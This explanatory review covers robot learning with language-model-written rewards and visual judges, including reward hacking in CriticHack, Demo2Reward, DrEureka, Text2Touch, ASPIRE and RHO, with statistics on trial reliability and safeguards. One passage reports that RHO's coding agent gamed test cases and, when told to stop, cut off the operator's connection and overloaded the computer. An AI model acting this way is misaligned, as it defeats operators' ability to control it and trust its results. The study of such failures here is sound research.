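Tests on recorded videos would not have predicted these results. In Liang, Lin and colleagues' benchmark, SOLE-R1 scored only 0.20 for ranking finished attempts, while Robometer scored 0.47. SOLE-R1 detected 49% of setbacks and Robometer 26%, but most of the setbacks SOLE-R1 reported were false alarms. Schroeder and colleagues ran the training comparison themselves, and they warn that policies can still exploit errors in SOLE-R1's rewards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest general models, so newer ones might do better.

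### Paying for half the task

A general model can mistakenly report success because the instruction is vague. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to judge a simulated robot that had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The judge often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. When they trained a policy on these verdicts, its reward rose steadily, but it never completed the task.

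Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins. It needs three to ten successful demonstrations, with labels that show when the task is complete. The program makes a clip of each demonstration up to every time step, so one demonstration yields many unfinished attempts and a few finished ones. A second vision-language model looks at some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new version if it improves the following score:

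score = TNR + 0.01 · TPR

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts.

In the can-placing task, the judge given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject every clip would score almost as high, at 1.000. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers after reaching such an instruction, so they run ten searches and keep the best result.

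Giving up almost a third of the true successes makes sense for a reward. A false negative slows learning, because the robot has to succeed again before it is rewarded, while a false positive teaches the policy the wrong behavior. With the new instructions, success rates in Meta-World rose by up to 40%, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written success test.

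Some of the new instructions describe the scene incorrectly. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because it looks red to the judge when the gripper lines up with it. Such wording may stop working if the lighting or the camera changes. The method also learns only from successful demonstrations, so its examples of failure all come from attempts that went on to succeed, and none shows a robot performing the right action on the wrong object.

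### When success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of failure. A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

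The starting policy had learned from 167 demonstrations, without any reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. The reward, given at the end of each attempt, was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of video. In a control experiment, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, read from the simulator. The table shows the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy.

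| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs with Robometer increased both successes and wrong-object failures. The control used the same starting policy, scene and training algorithm, but its small rise in wrong-object failures is within the margin of error. The reward must therefore have caused the difference. With Robometer, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, so someone who tracked only that number would have concluded that training was working.

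Luo and colleagues also tried the procedure Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress at every step and stops once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. With this procedure, wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points.

The effect carried over to a real Franka arm and cabinet. Luo and colleagues did each type of training in simulation, then ran 120 real-world trials with the starting policy and 120 with the policies from each type of training.

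| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14-point difference in wrong-object failures is uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 25 points. But each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies.

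#### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Before training began, Robometer's scores separated the policy's successes from most of its failures, but barely from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Of the starting policy's 512 attempts, 88 succeeded, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in some other way, usually by making little progress. Robometer's AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.850 across all failures, where 0.5 is chance level. It was 0.914 for the 352 other failures and 0.539 for the 72 wrong-drawer failures.

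The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(72/424) · 0.539 + (352/424) · 0.914 ≈ 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. When a test set contains many easy failures, the overall AUROC can therefore hide a model's complete inability to recognise the failure that matters most.

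Luo and colleagues traced the error to how Robometer uses the instruction. When they gave it the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", it scored nearly all of them close to zero, so the instruction does affect its scores. But with "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. RoboReward made the same mistake. Both models detect that a robot is opening a drawer, but their scores don't reliably reflect which drawer the instruction names.

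#### Which behaviours become more common

A short calculation shows why training increased both outcomes. Reinforcement learning that starts from an existing policy often balances a higher reward against staying close to that policy. In its standard form, it maximises

E[r] − β · KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

E[r] is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, even when a bigger change would increase the expected reward.

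To simplify, suppose that all attempts with the same outcome c get the same score r_c. Let p_c be the share of attempts with this outcome before training and q_c the share afterwards. The expression then becomes

Σ q_c · r_c − β · Σ q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

and the shares must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a tiny share from one outcome to another can't bring any gain. This is only true if r_c − β · ln(q_c / p_c) has the same value for every outcome. Solving for q_c gives

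q_c = p_c · e^(r_c/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. This is called an *exponential tilt*, since it multiplies each old share by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

In the drawer task, the average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for the rest. For 1/β = 1, the three factors are e^0.64 = 1.90, e^0.61 = 1.84 and e^0.18 = 1.20. Multiplying them by the old shares gives 0.326, 0.259 and 0.822, which add up to Z = 1.41. Dividing each product by Z gives the second row of the table.

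| Strength of optimisation, 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 29.7% | 23.0% | 47.3% | 0.42 |

Both outcomes grow at the expense of the other failures. Robometer does score successes slightly higher, but this makes little difference at first, because an outcome becomes more common whenever its score is above the current average:

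change in ln q_c per unit of 1/β = r_c − average score

At the start, this is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 for successes and 0.61 − 0.32 = 0.29 for wrong-object failures. The wrong-object share would begin to shrink only after the average score passed 0.61, when the share would be about 37%. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for any failure, the wrong-object share would fall from the start, reaching 10.9% at 1/β = 1.

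Real scores vary within each outcome, and training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues applied the tilt to the individual scores of the 512 attempts and chose β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the formula underestimated the harm.

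#### When the judge prefers the failure

Stronger optimisation can lower the success rate. Luo and colleagues tested this with a different starting policy, which had already had some training on visual rewards. Robometer gave the policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.70 and its successes 0.63. The policy, which turns random numbers into movements, stayed fixed. Training changed only how often the system chose each of 24 fixed sets of random numbers.

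In one run, the system began with 12 successes and 8 wrong-object failures in 64 attempts. After it learned to choose the sets that Robometer scored highest, it had 4 successes and 54 wrong-object failures. When the true outcome guided the choice instead, it had 54 successes and 1 wrong-object failure. The fixed policy could do the task well, but the judge's scores led the system to the wrong drawer.

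When people suspect reward hacking, they usually look for this pattern, in which the judge's score rises while true success falls. When Luo and colleagues trained all of the same starting policy's movement-generating network on Robometer's scores, success rose by 8.4 points, so this warning sign was absent, but wrong-object failures also rose by 3.8 points. Of the test attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

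### Why a low error rate is not enough

The drawer experiment is an example of a more general problem, which *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls an *error-regret mismatch*. A learned reward can have a low error on test data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning it performs far worse than the best policy available. This happens mainly because training changes the behaviour that the reward has to score.

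Suppose a judge is right about every attempt except those in which the gripper blocks the camera, which it always wrongly accepts. If these attempts make up 1% of the test videos, the judge is 99% accurate. But a policy trained on its verdicts can earn the full reward by blocking the camera every time, and the judge's accuracy on that policy's attempts is then zero.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case, but that no fixed error rate is low enough for every set of test data. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how thoroughly the data cover the behaviours that a policy might learn. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as the β term does.

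Luo and colleagues' results agree. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, wrong-object failures rose by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at the four stages they measured. Stopping early would have reduced the harm, but it would also have lost most of the gain in success.

### Checking the judge before training

The tilt depends only on how the judge scores the starting policy, so it can reveal a problem before training begins. Luo and colleagues turn this into a check with four steps:

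1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

In the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other attempt, so their 0.61 is compared with the overall average of 0.32. The second task, stacking, needed a different comparison. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a cube of nearly the same red beside it. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so attempts that stacked the wrong cube replaced ones that would have stacked the right cube.

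Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one particular position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the wrong cube was in that position. With the wrong cube there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When they swapped the two cubes but kept the same judge, robot and instruction, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%.

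The check was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full movement-generating network, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. This strongly supports the rule, but the studies cover only two tasks and one kind of mistake.

The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Each attempt in the check also needs a label. In simulation, a program can label attempts from the positions of the objects, once a person has defined what counts as a wrong-object failure. On a real robot, a person can label them by watching the videos.

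More seriously, the check only covers behaviour the starting policy already shows. If the policy never holds its gripper in front of the camera, the check can't show how the judge would score that. ASD trains most of its policies from random weights, so there would be almost nothing to compare. The check would be more useful partway through training, or for ASD's quests, which start from a skill the robot already has.

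### Repairing the reward

If the check predicts problems, the reward has to change. One simple change is to score each video twice, once with the right instruction and once with an instruction that names the wrong drawer, and subtract the second score from the first. This made the reward worse, because most wrong-object failures then ranked above successes.

Training a separate success detector worked much better. Luo and colleagues trained a small one for the drawer task on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. In six training runs with the detector as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points on average and wrong-object failures did not increase. But the detector works only for this task, so a new task would need new labels.

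Their other solution needs no labels of success or failure. After each attempt, the program copies the simulation state and, in the copy, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. It then re-renders the video frames and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed, so there is no apparent progress to reward. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successful attempts kept almost all of their score.

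With this re-rendered reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which matches training on the true drawer opening. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the wrong cube. On the real arm, the drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer score.

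Two control experiments show that the fix depends on putting the objects back. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not solve the problem. Giving no reward whenever another object had moved by more than a millimetre was too strict, because the robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

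The repair would suit ASD's table, where the program already has the position of every object and most tasks name the objects involved. A real scene can't be reset and filmed again like this, so the training has to happen in simulation. The repair also hides any damage to the other objects. A robot that opens the right drawer and sweeps a plate onto the floor would get the same score as one that leaves the plate alone, because the program puts the plate back before Robometer scores the images.

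## Do these skills hold up on real robots?

In the 2024 preprints, Zhao and colleagues trained and tested ASD's skills only in Isaac Sim. The abstract of the 2026 journal article doesn't mention a real robot, and Zhao's thesis repeats the simulated set-up. These results don't show whether the policies would work on a real Panda arm. Other researchers have moved skills with model-written rewards from simulation to hardware, and their results show what that transfer requires.

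### What the simulator provides for free

A skill can fail on hardware because real physics differs from simulated physics. The simulator needs values for the friction between cube and gripper, the mass of the cube and the strength of each motor, and any of these can be wrong. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because training keeps whatever earns reward in the simulation, including a grip that holds only at the simulated friction. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a robot can often raise its simulated score by overexerting its motors.

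Sensing is another problem, because ASD's policies, success functions and visual judge all use the exact object positions that the simulator supplies. On a real table, software would have to estimate these positions from camera images. The estimates would contain errors and arrive late, and the arm could block the camera's view of the cube as the fingers close around it.

Even a skill that transfers from simulation to a real robot can become less reliable. The CriticHack policies trained on the true drawer opening succeeded in about 31% of simulated attempts but only 20% of trials on a real arm.

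### Preparing a reward for hardware

DrEureka extends Eureka, which searches for the reward function whose policy scores best in simulation. For a real robot, the aim is to find a reward function r and a range of simulated physics T that maximise

F_real(A(r, T))

A(r, T) is the policy that results from training with this reward and these physics, and F_real is its performance on the real robot. The search can't measure F_real without running unfinished policies on hardware, so DrEureka works in three steps in simulation:

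1. GPT-4 writes reward functions as in Eureka, but the prompt also contains a safety instruction. It asks for terms that keep the robot stable and its movements smooth.
2. The program takes the best resulting policy and changes one physical quantity at a time, such as friction. It records the range of values within which the policy still does the task.
3. GPT-4 receives these ranges, decides which quantities to vary and narrows the ranges. A new policy then trains in simulations that draw their values at random from them.

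People could add a penalty for rough movement after the reward search, but a penalty that outweighed the other terms might make the robot too cautious to do the task. With the safety instruction, the model can balance all the terms together.

The random variation in step 3 is an established technique called *domain randomisation*. A policy that can walk at many levels of friction is more likely to cope with the friction of a real floor. But too much variation makes training harder, so the ranges matter. For the bounciness of surfaces, GPT-4 chose the lower half of the range because the task did not involve bouncing.

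Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 choose 16 sets of ranges and tested all the resulting policies on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The robot had to walk along a five-metre track at two metres per second.

| Reward function | Physics varied during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
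| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full ranges from step 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 without the ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The plain Eureka policy could not walk on the real robot. The policy in the next row also trained without varied physics, but it used the reward written under the safety instruction and walked at 1.21 metres per second. This suggests that the instruction made most of the difference, although each row is based on a single reward function. Varying the physics as well raised the average speed to 1.66 metres per second.

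GPT-4's knowledge of physics was of little use without the measured ranges. When GPT-4 chose values without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the controller's emergency cut-off for motor power.

The comparison with the human design slightly favours DrEureka, because the human-designed policy had to learn a range of speeds. Ma and colleagues also had to test all 16 policies on the robot to find the best one. Each policy trains under its own simulated physics, so their scores in simulation aren't comparable, and DrEureka has no other way to choose one beforehand.

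The choice of policy matters more for tasks with little room for error. In a second experiment, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The best DrEureka policy managed about one and a half turns, compared with half a turn for the human design. The average DrEureka policy managed about three quarters of a turn but held the cube for only 16 seconds, while the human design never dropped it. A DrEureka policy picked at random would probably have held the cube less securely than the human design.

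Ma and colleagues also tried a task that nobody had written a reward for, walking on top of a yoga ball. The simulator could not model a soft, bouncy ball accurately, but the robot stayed on a real one for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 in simulation, where the random variation made the task harder. In the lab, a loose strap connected the robot to a person in case it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot kept walking on the ball for more than four minutes.

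### Replacing known positions with touch

Researchers can use a policy that relies on exact object positions to train one that doesn't. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for a four-fingered hand with fingertip touch sensors. The hand had to turn an object while holding it clear of the palm, with the palm facing up or down.

A *teacher* policy first trains in simulation with a reward written by a language model. It receives the object's position, orientation and speed, which only the simulator knows. A *student* policy then learns to copy the teacher from joint and touch readings alone, by minimising the average of

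|a_student − a_teacher|²

where a is the action each policy chooses at the same moment. Only the student runs on the real hand, where it sends 20 commands a second.

The reward search needed changes before it worked. The simulated hand has more than 70 variables, and with Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models tested wrote a reward that taught the task. Field and colleagues listed every variable with its type, which reduced coding errors. They also let the model set the size of the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object. Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success, which has little effect if the model's other terms are much larger. With both changes, all five models wrote rewards that beat the human-written one in simulation, measured by turns per attempt.

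Field and colleagues then tested students on the real hand, three trained on rewards written by three of the models and one trained on the human-written reward. The trials covered ten household objects and six combinations of palm direction and rotation axis, and each lasted up to 30 seconds. The simulated columns show how the same students did with unfamiliar shapes.

| Author of the reward | Turns, simulated | Seconds held, simulated | Turns, real | Seconds held, real |
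|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.44 | 25.1 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.62 | 22.5 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.68 | 21.3 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.47 | 23.4 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

On the real hand, the DeepSeek reward led to 38% more turns than the human-written reward, and the hand held the object 25% longer. The DeepSeek student did better in four of the six combinations and slightly worse in the other two.

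The students' ranking in simulation poorly predicted their ranking on the real hand. The student trained on the human-written reward held objects longest in simulation but for the shortest time in reality, while the student trained on DeepSeek's reward rose from third for turns in simulation to first in reality. Field and colleagues suggest that the model-written rewards encouraged faster movements, which made the policies sensitive to small changes in contact. The simulator's rigid fingertips produce abrupt signals, but the real hand's soft fingertips produce smooth signals that let it react before the object slips. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

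If simulated and real rankings can differ this much, ASD may discard the policy that would have worked best on hardware, because it selects policies by simulated success rate. A system meant for real robots would do better to keep several candidates and choose among them after some real trials.

In Text2Touch, people supplied the task, the measure of success and the sequence of practice targets, and they had to put dropped objects back in the hand. The paper therefore does not show that a robot can discover skills and transfer them on its own.

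### Skills stored as programs

DrEureka and Text2Touch both store the finished skill as a neural network. Jena and colleagues contrast this with skills stored as code, which a system can improve by editing rather than by training. Two systems from 2026 store skills as code. Their tasks come with a way to measure success, so the systems don't have to invent one, as ASD does.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write Python programs that call ready-made commands for locating objects, planning movements and grasping. For each command, the system records the input, the result and the camera images from just before and after. The model uses these records to find which command failed, then rewrites the program and runs it again. If repeated repairs don't help enough, it writes several different programs and builds on the best ones.

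In one simulated task, a robot had to fetch a radio from a table. It saw the radio but failed to reach it. The records showed that the movement planner kept returning errors because the program sent the robot too close to the table. The model changed the program to try approaching from other directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

ASPIRE stores the lesson from such a repair as a skill, which describes what the failure looks like, when the fix applies and what to do, often with a few lines of code. Unlike ASD's skills, which are behaviours that the robot can run, these are advice for writing the next program. ASPIRE adds a skill to its library only if a fresh copy of the language model can use it to repeat the success on the original task.

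#### Results in simulation

The main test was LIBERO-Pro, a collection of simulated household tasks with altered object positions or instructions. Using Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded in 72% of attempts across 60 tasks, compared with 18% for an earlier coding system, CaP-Agent0. Without the detailed records or the search over several programs, ASPIRE's success rate was 14%. Adding the records raised it to 62%, and adding the search brought it to 72%. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE reached 99% across 80 tasks.

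Lu and colleagues also tested whether the library helps with new tasks. They filled it with lessons from 90 mostly short tasks, then had Opus 4.6 write one program for each of 20 longer tasks, with no chance to debug. The programs succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for CaP-Agent0. With an empty library, ASPIRE succeeded 5% of the time, so almost all of the advantage came from the stored lessons.

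The results behind the 31% average were very uneven. Ten of the 20 programs never succeeded, while four succeeded more than 80% of the time. Success sometimes fell as the library grew. For one version of a task with a stove and a coffee pot, it dropped from 68% with 50 source tasks to 26% with 90. This could be chance, since each result depends on a single program. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ASPIRE checks entries only when they join the library, so some may later become outdated or misleading.

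In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), the language model edits a collection of program files and tests them in simulation before the robot is put to use. The system keeps every version that does best on at least one test case, because a version that is weak overall may contain a useful idea. The final program then runs without a language model correcting its code.

RHO succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 attempts at the 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0. ASPIRE's 72% is not directly comparable, because ASPIRE practised on the altered tasks and RHO only on the originals. On Robosuite, a set of seven tasks for one or two arms, RHO reached 70.0% and CaP-Agent0 68.3%, although RHO was much better at passing an object between two arms (86% against 20%) and worse at restacking cubes (54% against 89%). CaP-Agent0 could call its language model up to 66 times per attempt,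 so RHO's main advantage on Robosuite is that the robot doesn't have to wait for those calls.

#### Results on hardware

Elmaaroufi and colleagues tested RHO only in simulation. They expect its programs to work on real robots once someone adapts the object recognition and adjusts the numerical settings.

Lu and colleagues did test ASPIRE's skills on hardware. They gave GPT-5.5 three lessons learned with a simulated Franka arm, and it wrote and debugged programs for a real two-armed robot that uses different commands. The table compares results with and without the relevant lesson. Tokens are the pieces of text the model reads and writes, so the number of tokens indicates how much debugging was needed.

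| Task | Successes without the lesson | Successes with it | Tokens without (millions) | Tokens with (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 | 81.7 |

The lessons reduced debugging in all three tasks, which is good evidence that they are useful beyond one simulator. The success rates are less certain because they come from repeated trials of the first program that worked, according to NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, the project page for ASPIRE. Another round of debugging might have produced a much better or worse program. Lu and colleagues also chose the three lessons, so the results don't show how often a lesson picked at random would help.

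In another experiment, the real robot learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, with GPT-6 Astra choosing each movement. It failed to solve the cube in the first session but solved it in the next two. The average time per turn fell from 17 minutes to eight and then to three. The first solution took only five turns, so the cube can't have been thoroughly scrambled that time. The second took 25 turns. A person gave the model initial guidance and reset the scene between sessions.

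### What can a person check by reading?

A person can read the reward and success functions that ASD stores with each policy, and might notice that a success test is too loose. But the code shows only what training rewarded. The learned behaviour is in the network's weights, a long list of numbers, so a person has to run the policy to find out what it does.

A program is easier to inspect than a neural network. If a stacking program never opens the gripper, a reader can see that the robot will not release the cube. Whether the robot releases it remained unclear for ASD's stacking policy. A reader can also see when the robot will retry and what it will do if a grasp fails. The best RHO program, for instance, rejects detected objects of an implausible size and checks that the arm can reach a grasp before attempting it. If such a rule is wrong, a person can edit that line, whereas changing a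 network usually requires retraining it.

Even a readable program leaves important things out of view:

- **Object recognition.** A line that asks for the position of the mug looks correct even if the vision model behind it returns the position of a bowl.
- **Movement.** In ASPIRE, the program usually specifies where the gripper should go, and separate planning software chooses the path.
- **Numerical settings.** A reader can see that the gripper should descend two centimetres further, but not whether that distance only suits the simulator.
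- **Frequency.** The code lists the possible responses to a failure but doesn't show how often the robot will need them.

Readable code is also only useful if someone reads it. In early RHO experiments, the coding agent wrote solutions that only worked for particular test cases. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues told it to stop, in one run it cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer. They now keep the test code and scoring out of the agent's reach. A person could spot a list of memorised answers in a short program, but less easily in a large collection of files.

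Learned policies still have an advantage in tasks that need quick reactions. The Text2Touch hand adjusts its fingers 20 times a second in response to touch, while ASPIRE can do only what its ready-made commands allow. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine the two approaches, with a language model deciding what to do next and learned policies carrying out the movements. People can read the plan in such a system but still have to test each policy.

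### How many successful trials are enough?

Twenty successes in twenty trials look convincing, but they leave room for a fairly high failure rate. Suppose a skill fails with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

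A robot that has succeeded in all 40 of its trials could still fail about 7% of the time, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 0.072.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a robot completes 40 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 7%. A single failure raises that limit to 11%. The acceptable failure rate depends on the task, and 7% may be acceptable for sorting toy cubes but not for carrying hot drinks.

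The calculation also assumes that every failure is recorded as one. If a visual judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of failures, the limit rises to p/(1 − f). With GPT-4V's false-alarm rate of 9% in ASD, the limit after 40 accepted attempts would be about 8%, not much higher than before. But if the judge always accepts a certain kind of failure (f = 1), no number of trials will reveal it. A person or a direct measurement should therefore determine the outcome of the trials. Ma and colleagues, for example, measured how far and how fast their robot walked.

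The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Forty successes with the same cube in the same place are weak evidence that the robot can handle a different cube. Elmaaroufi and colleagues cite LIBERO-Pro results for two neural-network policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, trained on demonstrations of the original tasks. When the object positions or instructions changed, the policies succeeded 0% and 13% of the time.

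Trials should vary whatever is likely to vary in use, such as the objects, their positions, the lighting and the wording of the request. Field and colleagues did this well, using ten objects and six hand arrangements. Ma and colleagues tested their walking robot on artificial grass and a pavement, and with socks on its feet.

### Safeguards while the robot is running

No practical number of trials can cover every situation, so a real robot also needs limits that work even when the skill is wrong. The Go1's emergency cut-off, for example, stopped dangerous policies that nobody had identified as dangerous beforehand. An arm needs similar limits on its force, its speed and where it may move, and the controller must enforce them so that neither a policy nor a generated program can override them.

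Such limits would be particularly important for ASD. Its simulation doesn't report collisions, so a policy could learn to open the drawer while banging the gripper against the table. This might go unpenalized in simulation, but it could break the gripper on a real robot.

ASPIRE's real-robot system has some protection of this kind. The language model can use only approved commands, and the software checks the format of each request, blocks new movements while another is in progress, and marks camera images that are out of date. However, a report that a command succeeded confirms only that the robot moved as instructed. The language model still has to judge from the images whether the task is done. Lu and colleagues say ASPIRE still needs reliable success detection, safe resets and safety monitoring, among other things, before it can learn on real robots without supervision.

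Monitoring can also keep one failed step from making the next one fail. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that pulls on a drawer, then looks again before deciding whether to reach inside or pull once more. ASD doesn't check whether one stored policy has succeeded before starting the next. If the robot fails to open a drawer and then starts "put the cube in the drawer", it will push the cube against the closed drawer.

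Force limits and monitoring catch different problems. A force limit would stop an arm that is pressing a cube against a closed drawer, but not one that smoothly opens the wrong drawer. The monitor can detect this error only by comparing the scene with the instruction, and it can make the same mistakes as any other visual judge.
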